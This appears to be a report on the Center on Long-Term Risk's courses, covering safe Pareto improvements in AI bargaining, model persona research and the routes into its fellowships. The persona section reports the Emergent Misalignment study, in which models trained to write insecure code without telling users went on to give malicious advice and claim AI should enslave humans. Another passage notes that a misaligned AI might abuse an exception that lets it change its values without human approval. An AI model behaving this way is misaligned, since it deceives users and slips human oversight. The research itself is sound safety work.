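Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 paper, one of the two most formal readings on the course, is about delegated game-playing. Each party has a delegate who will play a game on its behalf, and does not know how the delegate will play. The parties can agree beforehand to give their delegates a different game. For example, the new game could have the same structure but replace war with a harmless outcome that the delegates are instructed to score as low as war. The delegates would then bargain as if war were still possible,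 but the parties would not suffer a war if bargaining failed.

This requires some assumptions, mainly that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the justification. The proof shows that the new game is better for everyone than having the delegates play the original one, but the parties might have a third option that is better still.

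The 2024 paper is about renegotiation, which changes what happens after bargaining fails. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands 50% of the influence, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device. With renegotiation, each makes the same demand, but if they fail to agree, both propose a fallback in which they try to seize power without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they follow the fallback. They still struggle for power, but both prefer this to B triggering the device.

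DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent would choose to use a safe Pareto improvement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had conceded everything the other side demanded. Roughly, an agent accepts only fallbacks that are no better for the other agent than if the other agent had surrendered completely, so neither has a reason to provoke a breakdown to reach the fallback.

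### Why demands must stay the same

Suppose two agents are splitting 10 units, and each demands either 6 or 4. With probability 0.2 both demand 6, and the resulting conflict leaves each with a loss of 10. Otherwise one gets 6 and the other gets 4, and each agent is equally likely to get the 6. Each agent expects 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = 2. If a harmless outcome worth 0 replaces the conflict and the demands stay the same, each expects 0.8 × 5 = 4.

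Now suppose that A, no longer afraid of conflict, always demands 6, while B still demands 6 with probability 0.6. B gets 0 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, which is 1.6 on average. This is less than the 2 that B expected when conflict was dangerous, so the change makes B worse off.

A gets only 2.4 on average, so it would do this only if it expected B to back down more often. But A has more reason to gamble when a clash is harmless. If A is sure to get 4 by demanding 4, and a clash gives it −10, demanding 6 is better on average when the chance that B demands 4 is above 7/8. If a clash gives A 0 instead, that chance only has to be above 2/3.

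Therefore, neither using an SPI nor knowing that one is available may change the agents' demands. Otherwise, an agent who foresaw A's behaviour would refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this requirement. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to use the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known about the refusal in advance.

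An agent can meet participation independence without meeting foreknowledge independence. For example, it might demand 60% of a prize whether or not its rival takes part, but only because it expected the rival to take part. It would have demanded 50% if it had known the rival would not. CLR has a clearer argument for participation independence and has not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

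In discussing foreknowledge independence, the Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2021 objection by the researcher Vojta Kovarik, who argued that SPIs work fully as intended only if people also behave outside the negotiation as though SPIs did not exist. In his example, a caravan promises to respond to toy guns as it would to real ones, so that bandits can rob it without shooting anyone. This makes resistance safer, which gives merchants a reason to send out caravans that resist. Bandits who foresee this have a reason to keep their real guns. Nobody needs to cheat on purpose, because merchants whose caravans happen to resist could make more money and gradually replace the others.

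Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer already knew about this requirement, and that it is realistic in some situations. For instance, two people could sign a contract to pay their lawyers only according to the results of the safer game, which would give the lawyers no reason to bargain differently. Another reader suggested that the caravan could promise to resist only as often as it would have if real guns were the only option. Kovarik agreed that this would work, but did not see how people could make such a promise, because a world without SPIs might be so different. He thought it more realistic for very advanced AI. His objection is therefore most serious while people are still choosing how aggressive to make their AI systems.

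Kovarik responded to the 2026 agenda by asking for a list of scenarios in which SPIs should help. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important but was unsure what kind Kovarik had in mind. The request is reasonable, because the doomsday example explains the mechanism but doesn't show how often real AI systems could use it.

### The 2026 agenda and the first tests of models

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without its help. It works on SPIs because AI systems or their developers might accidentally rule them out first. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. It believes this would add very little risk of misalignment, but does not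 argue the point in detail, and a misaligned AI might try to abuse the exception.

Part of the agenda is conceptual research on when agents would choose SPIs. The 2024 proof assumes that agents commit themselves independently of one another and can verify how others would have acted in different circumstances. It also assumes that an agent does not expect agents who refuse SPIs to bargain harder against those who use them. CLR wants to know which of these assumptions it can relax. It also thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so leaves the agent open to exploitation. CLR hopes to use the research to persuade AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort.

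Another part is testing current models for clear mistakes. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, misidentify an SPI even after reading a definition, or reject one because it misunderstood the other side's incentives. CLR plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. It focuses on narrow mistakes because broader changes to how models bargain could backfire, for example by delaying commitments that would have made SPIs possible.

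*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for these tests, a rough standard for what counts as a clear mistake, and next steps that build on DiGiovanni's first attempts. The plan does not yet provide evidence of how often models make such mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much it can learn about future models from current ones.

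CLR also wants to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research. Its informal impression in April 2026 was that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, though useful for some tasks. This may already be out of date. CLR is developing a benchmark to track which research tasks it can trust models to do.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum

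The Cooperative AI Foundation, which is separate from CLR, has a public introductory curriculum. Its opening section, *What is Cooperative AI?*, starts with a short video and has about an hour and a half of required material. By the end, learners should be able to explain why alignment may not be enough when several AI systems interact, which is also a central claim of CLR's 2022 series. They should also understand how classic game theory problems could apply to AI, and be able to give examples of research questions about the safety of interacting language models.

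The curriculum is broader than CLR's work on s-risks, covering the benefits of using AI to help people cooperate as well as the dangers of interactions between AI systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper that inspired the foundation's work, gives examples of cooperation problems ranging from scheduling meetings and driving on motorways to peace and pandemic preparedness. Someone who does not share CLR's focus on suffering could therefore still find the curriculum useful. It also requires less technical knowledge at the start than CLR's SPI course, whose applicants should already know some game theory.

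## How the courses changed and how they bring people into the field

### The rounds from 2022 to 2026

CLR first called its general introduction the S-risk Introductory Fellowship, then the Foundations Course, and now calls it the Fundamentals Program. In 2026 it added the specialised course on SPIs.

| Course | Dates | Length and weekly hours | Subjects | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory Fellowship | February to March 2022 | Six weeks, 3–5 hours | AI conflict, malevolent actors | Readings, group sessions, individual calls |
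| Introductory Fellowship, second round | January to February 2024 | Six weeks, 3–5 hours | AI conflict, malevolent actors, a final topic chosen by each group | Readings, one-hour discussions, talks, optional career calls |
| Foundations Course | December 2024 to January 2025 | Four weeks, hours not announced | Safety with several AI systems, governance, epistemology, malevolent or fanatical actors, macrostrategy | Group calls, with an option to take part without them |
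| Fundamentals Program | 25 January to 1 March 2026 | Five weeks, about 5 hours | Model personas, macrostrategy, SPIs, safety with several AI systems, some related areas | Weekly readings |
| SPI Fundamentals Program | 3 to 28 August 2026 | Four weeks, 5–7 hours | SPIs and AI conflict | Readings, exercises, online discussion, office hours, optional paid project |
| Fundamentals Program | 20 November to 21 December 2026 | About four weeks, about 5 hours | Same as early 2026 | Weekly readings and meetings |

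The general course used to run for six weeks at 3 to 5 hours a week and now runs for four weeks at 5 hours a week. The total is now 20 hours, which is within the earlier range of 18 to 30.

Individual contact with researchers was a bigger part of the early rounds. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned weekly calls between participants and people working on s-risks. By the second round, a career call was optional, though CLR researchers also joined the discussions of their own topics, according to CLR's *S-risk Introductory Fellowship* page. CLR mentions no calls or talks in its description of the current program. It now offers career coaching separately, year-round, according to its *Work with us* page.

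In late 2024 CLR split the fellowship into a Foundations Course and more technical S-Risk Seminars. The course was for people who had talked with CLR about s-risks for less than about ten hours. The seminars would follow and be open only to people who had taken the course or already knew as much. CLR had not decided how many seminars to hold, or whether each would last several weeks or a few days.

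There is no sign that any seminar took place. CLR had also planned another Foundations Course for 2025, but its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists only the end of the first one and attributes that year's reduced community work to staff departures. The SPI course is the closest thing to a seminar that CLR has run since. It is technical and covers one topic, but applicants need no prior familiarity with CLR's research.

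The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) records an introductory fellowship with 24 participants in February and March 2023, but this is most likely the early 2024 round listed under the wrong year. CLR called the 2024 round its "second-ever", and Clifton's review of 2023 mentions career calls and the summer fellowship but no introductory fellowship. The trustees signed the 2023 report in October 2024, after the 2024 round had taken place. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) lists 23 participants for that round.

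### From AI conflict to model personas

The first two rounds focused on AI conflict and malevolent actors. In January 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed its model persona agenda first in the course description and malevolent people last, among "other relevant areas". CLR is still interested in malevolence, since the persona agenda is largely about how an AI system could acquire the traits that make a sadistic dictator dangerous.

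Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) argue in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that personas help predict how a language model will behave in situations its developers never trained it for. A persona's traits tend to occur together in the text a model learns from, so if training rewards a few of them, the model may start to display the others as well.

The best-known example is in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, including Niels Warncke and Daniel Tan. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, in response to prompts unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The contrast fits the persona explanation, since a teacher might write insecure code for a class, but only a careless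 or malicious programmer would give it to a user without saying so.

Harmless training material can have a similar effect. In a project he began as a CLR summer fellow, Anders Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on text expressing unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9% of the time on average.

CLR researchers also look for ways to prevent this, such as inoculation prompting, which Tan developed during his own summer fellowship. Suppose every answer in the training data is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. The developer adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removes it after training. The model then answers in English, in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising,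 so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. But a 2026 paper in CLR's catalogue notes that prompts similar to the instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and that the wanted trait becomes weaker under ordinary prompts.

These experiments show that narrow training can produce broadly malicious behaviour in current models, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a future AI would want to cause large-scale suffering. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, a 2025 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Warncke and his co-authors call the work "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. The bet could fail if strong optimisation pushes every capable AI towards the same traits, whatever persona it started with, or if advanced systems have personas too alien for human intuitions to be useful.

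One reader replied that models contain far too many latent personas to study all of them, and that researchers need to know which ones affect behaviour, when, and how strongly. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). This narrows the problem and brings the research closer to s-risks, but it does not show which personas matter in practice.

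### Why CLR turned to experiments

CLR had been testing language models since 2022, mostly for behaviour relevant to cooperation. At the end of 2023 Clifton wanted an empirical research agenda and staff to carry it out, partly because preventing spite in AI systems would require ways to measure it. He stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook took over.

A month later, Taylor and Cook (2025), in *2025 Plans*, wrote that most of CLR's research effort would go into experiments on language models. Many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community, and they wanted these groups to see CLR as a leader in at least one area. They considered three:

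- how models develop personas, and how developers' choices in training affect them
- how models behave in long interactions with other models, such as negotiations
- how to get AI assistants to help with strategic and other non-empirical research

The second was closest to CLR's older work on conflict, but the first became the main empirical agenda. In CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, Warncke explains that the previous agenda was about measuring properties that make s-risks more likely, especially through conflict. The new one is about how such properties arise and how to steer them, and it includes motives for causing suffering outside conflict, such as sadism and a desire to punish. He says CLR is studying something so general because nobody can examine the future systems it worries about and no single path to catastrophe looks especially likely, so it wants results that would be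 useful in many scenarios.

CLR chose personas partly because it could do visible experiments on them now and find collaborators, so the order of subjects in the course is not a ranking of dangers. CLR has not published an argument that malicious personas are more likely to cause s-risks than bargaining failures are, and SPIs remain one of its two main agendas.

### The way into research posts

All the general courses are for people who are seriously considering making s-risks a priority in their careers. Since late 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has also invited people who already work in overlapping fields, such as AI governance, and want to reduce s-risks through their current jobs. CLR tells applicants that some knowledge of AI safety debates will help.

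The usual next step is the Summer Research Fellowship, eight weeks of paid research with a mentor, normally in London. CLR has run it every year since 2020. It advises people to take the Fundamentals Program first, so that they know what the work involves, but does not require it.

The course is not a stage in selection for the Center on Long-Term Risk's summer fellowship. The center's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) page describes four stages, in order: a short form, written questions that take one to three hours, a paid research test of about eight hours, and an interview. Fellows received £4,925 a month.

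The readings are probably more useful to applicants interested in macrostrategy, such as which interventions might backfire, than to those interested in AI safety experiments. In 2026 CLR encouraged people interested in such experiments to apply even if they knew little about its work on s-risks. For these posts it mainly wanted research experience, preferably with language models. For macrostrategy it expected to take at most one fellow and looked for someone who already knew its work well.

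Eight fellows started in June 2026. Six worked on model personas, one on SPIs and one on macrostrategy. The SPI fellow had a mentor from outside CLR.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) created the SPI course because of this shortage. It estimated in 2026 that the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time people worked on SPIs, and wrote that newcomers had no established way to learn the subject. CLR planned to hire SPI researchers and meant the course to show participants whether the work suited them. The optional paid project gave them another week of practice, on tasks such as drafting a short proposal for a test of language models or criticising SPI research that a language model had written. Because so few people work in the field, one or two good hires would make a noticeable difference, so the course could be worthwhile even if most participants never worked on SPIs again.

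CLR's newer Research Affiliates Program is for more experienced people. Affiliates choose their own research on s-risks and work for CLR on renewable one-year contracts. CLR launched the program in June 2026, and four affiliates had joined by November, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Affiliates Program* (2026) page. Here too, CLR recommends the Fundamentals Program to newcomers but doesn't require it, though it expects them to know about as much as someone who has taken it.

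### What is known about participants

CLR has published very little about what happened to the people who took its reading courses. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) confirms that the first round had two groups of seven. Adding the 23 people in early 2024 gives 37 participants in the two fellowship rounds that certainly took place. No applicant figures were found for any round, and no participant figures were found for the Foundations Course or the 2026 courses.

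The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) reports that participants in the first round gave it an average of 8 out of 10 for overall satisfaction and 7.7 when asked to compare it with an ideal introductory fellowship. These averages come from at most 14 people and don't show whether the course affected their careers.

There is better evidence about the summer fellowship:

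| Year | Summer fellows |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025 | 4 |
| 2026 | 8 |

CLR deliberately made the group smaller in 2025, despite a record number of applications, to keep the mentoring good and the standard high. Most of the researchers CLR hired over the last four years had been summer fellows, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship* page.

Several of the nine fellows from 2022 stayed involved with CLR. Taylor joined the staff and later became research director. James Faville did community building, was the contact for the Foundations Course, and is now a Research Affiliate. Nathaniel Sauerberg mentored the SPI fellow in 2026. The fellowship supplies CLR with researchers, though CLR might have found some of them anyway. CLR admitted in 2022 that it had not systematically assessed how much difference it made to the careers of former fellows who went to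 other organisations.

None of this shows what the reading courses achieve. The enthusiastic testimonials on the fellowship page are about two months of supervised research, not a few weeks of reading and discussion. CLR has not published how many course participants later applied for the fellowship, or how many it accepted. Even those numbers would be hard to interpret, because the courses attract people who are already considering this career. Comparing participants with similar applicants who did not get a place would be more informative, but with groups this small the results might be inconclusive.

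CLR may not want large numbers of people. In 2022 it had calls or meetings with over 150 people and thought that perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable members of the community. It also thought that drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful, and kept much of its research unpublished for that reason. The same caution could help explain why it has published no syllabus, but a shortage of staff is at least as plausible, since CLR said in its review of that year that it planned to produce curated reading lists.

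### The Center for Reducing Suffering's course

CLR refers people who want to learn about s-risks outside its own priorities to the S-risk Introductory Fellowship, run by the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). The fellowship has almost the same name as CLR's old course, so the two are easy to confuse. For existential risks from AI, CLR recommends courses by BlueDot, a separate organisation.

When CLR announced the Foundations Course, a reader asked whether people who had taken the CRS course could go straight to the seminars. CLR said they could not, because the CRS course did not cover some of CLR's priority risks in enough detail. It described the two courses as "pretty complementary". The CRS course concentrates on a broad overview of s-risks and the reasons for prioritising them, while CLR's would spend little time on either and mostly discuss a few specific risks.

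This also suggests what CLR assigns. The first two essays in the old website menu are mainly about why s-risks should be a priority, so the Foundations Course probably spent little or no time on them. Someone still deciding whether to prioritize s-risks would do better to start with those essays or the CRS course and take CLR's course afterwards.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (2024) planned a second round of its course, a separate fellowship on suffering-focused ethics, and a series of introductory videos for early 2025. The videos would suit people who cannot commit to weekly meetings. Both of CLR's reading courses were closed to applications in early December 2026, and applications for the 2027 summer fellowship open in March.
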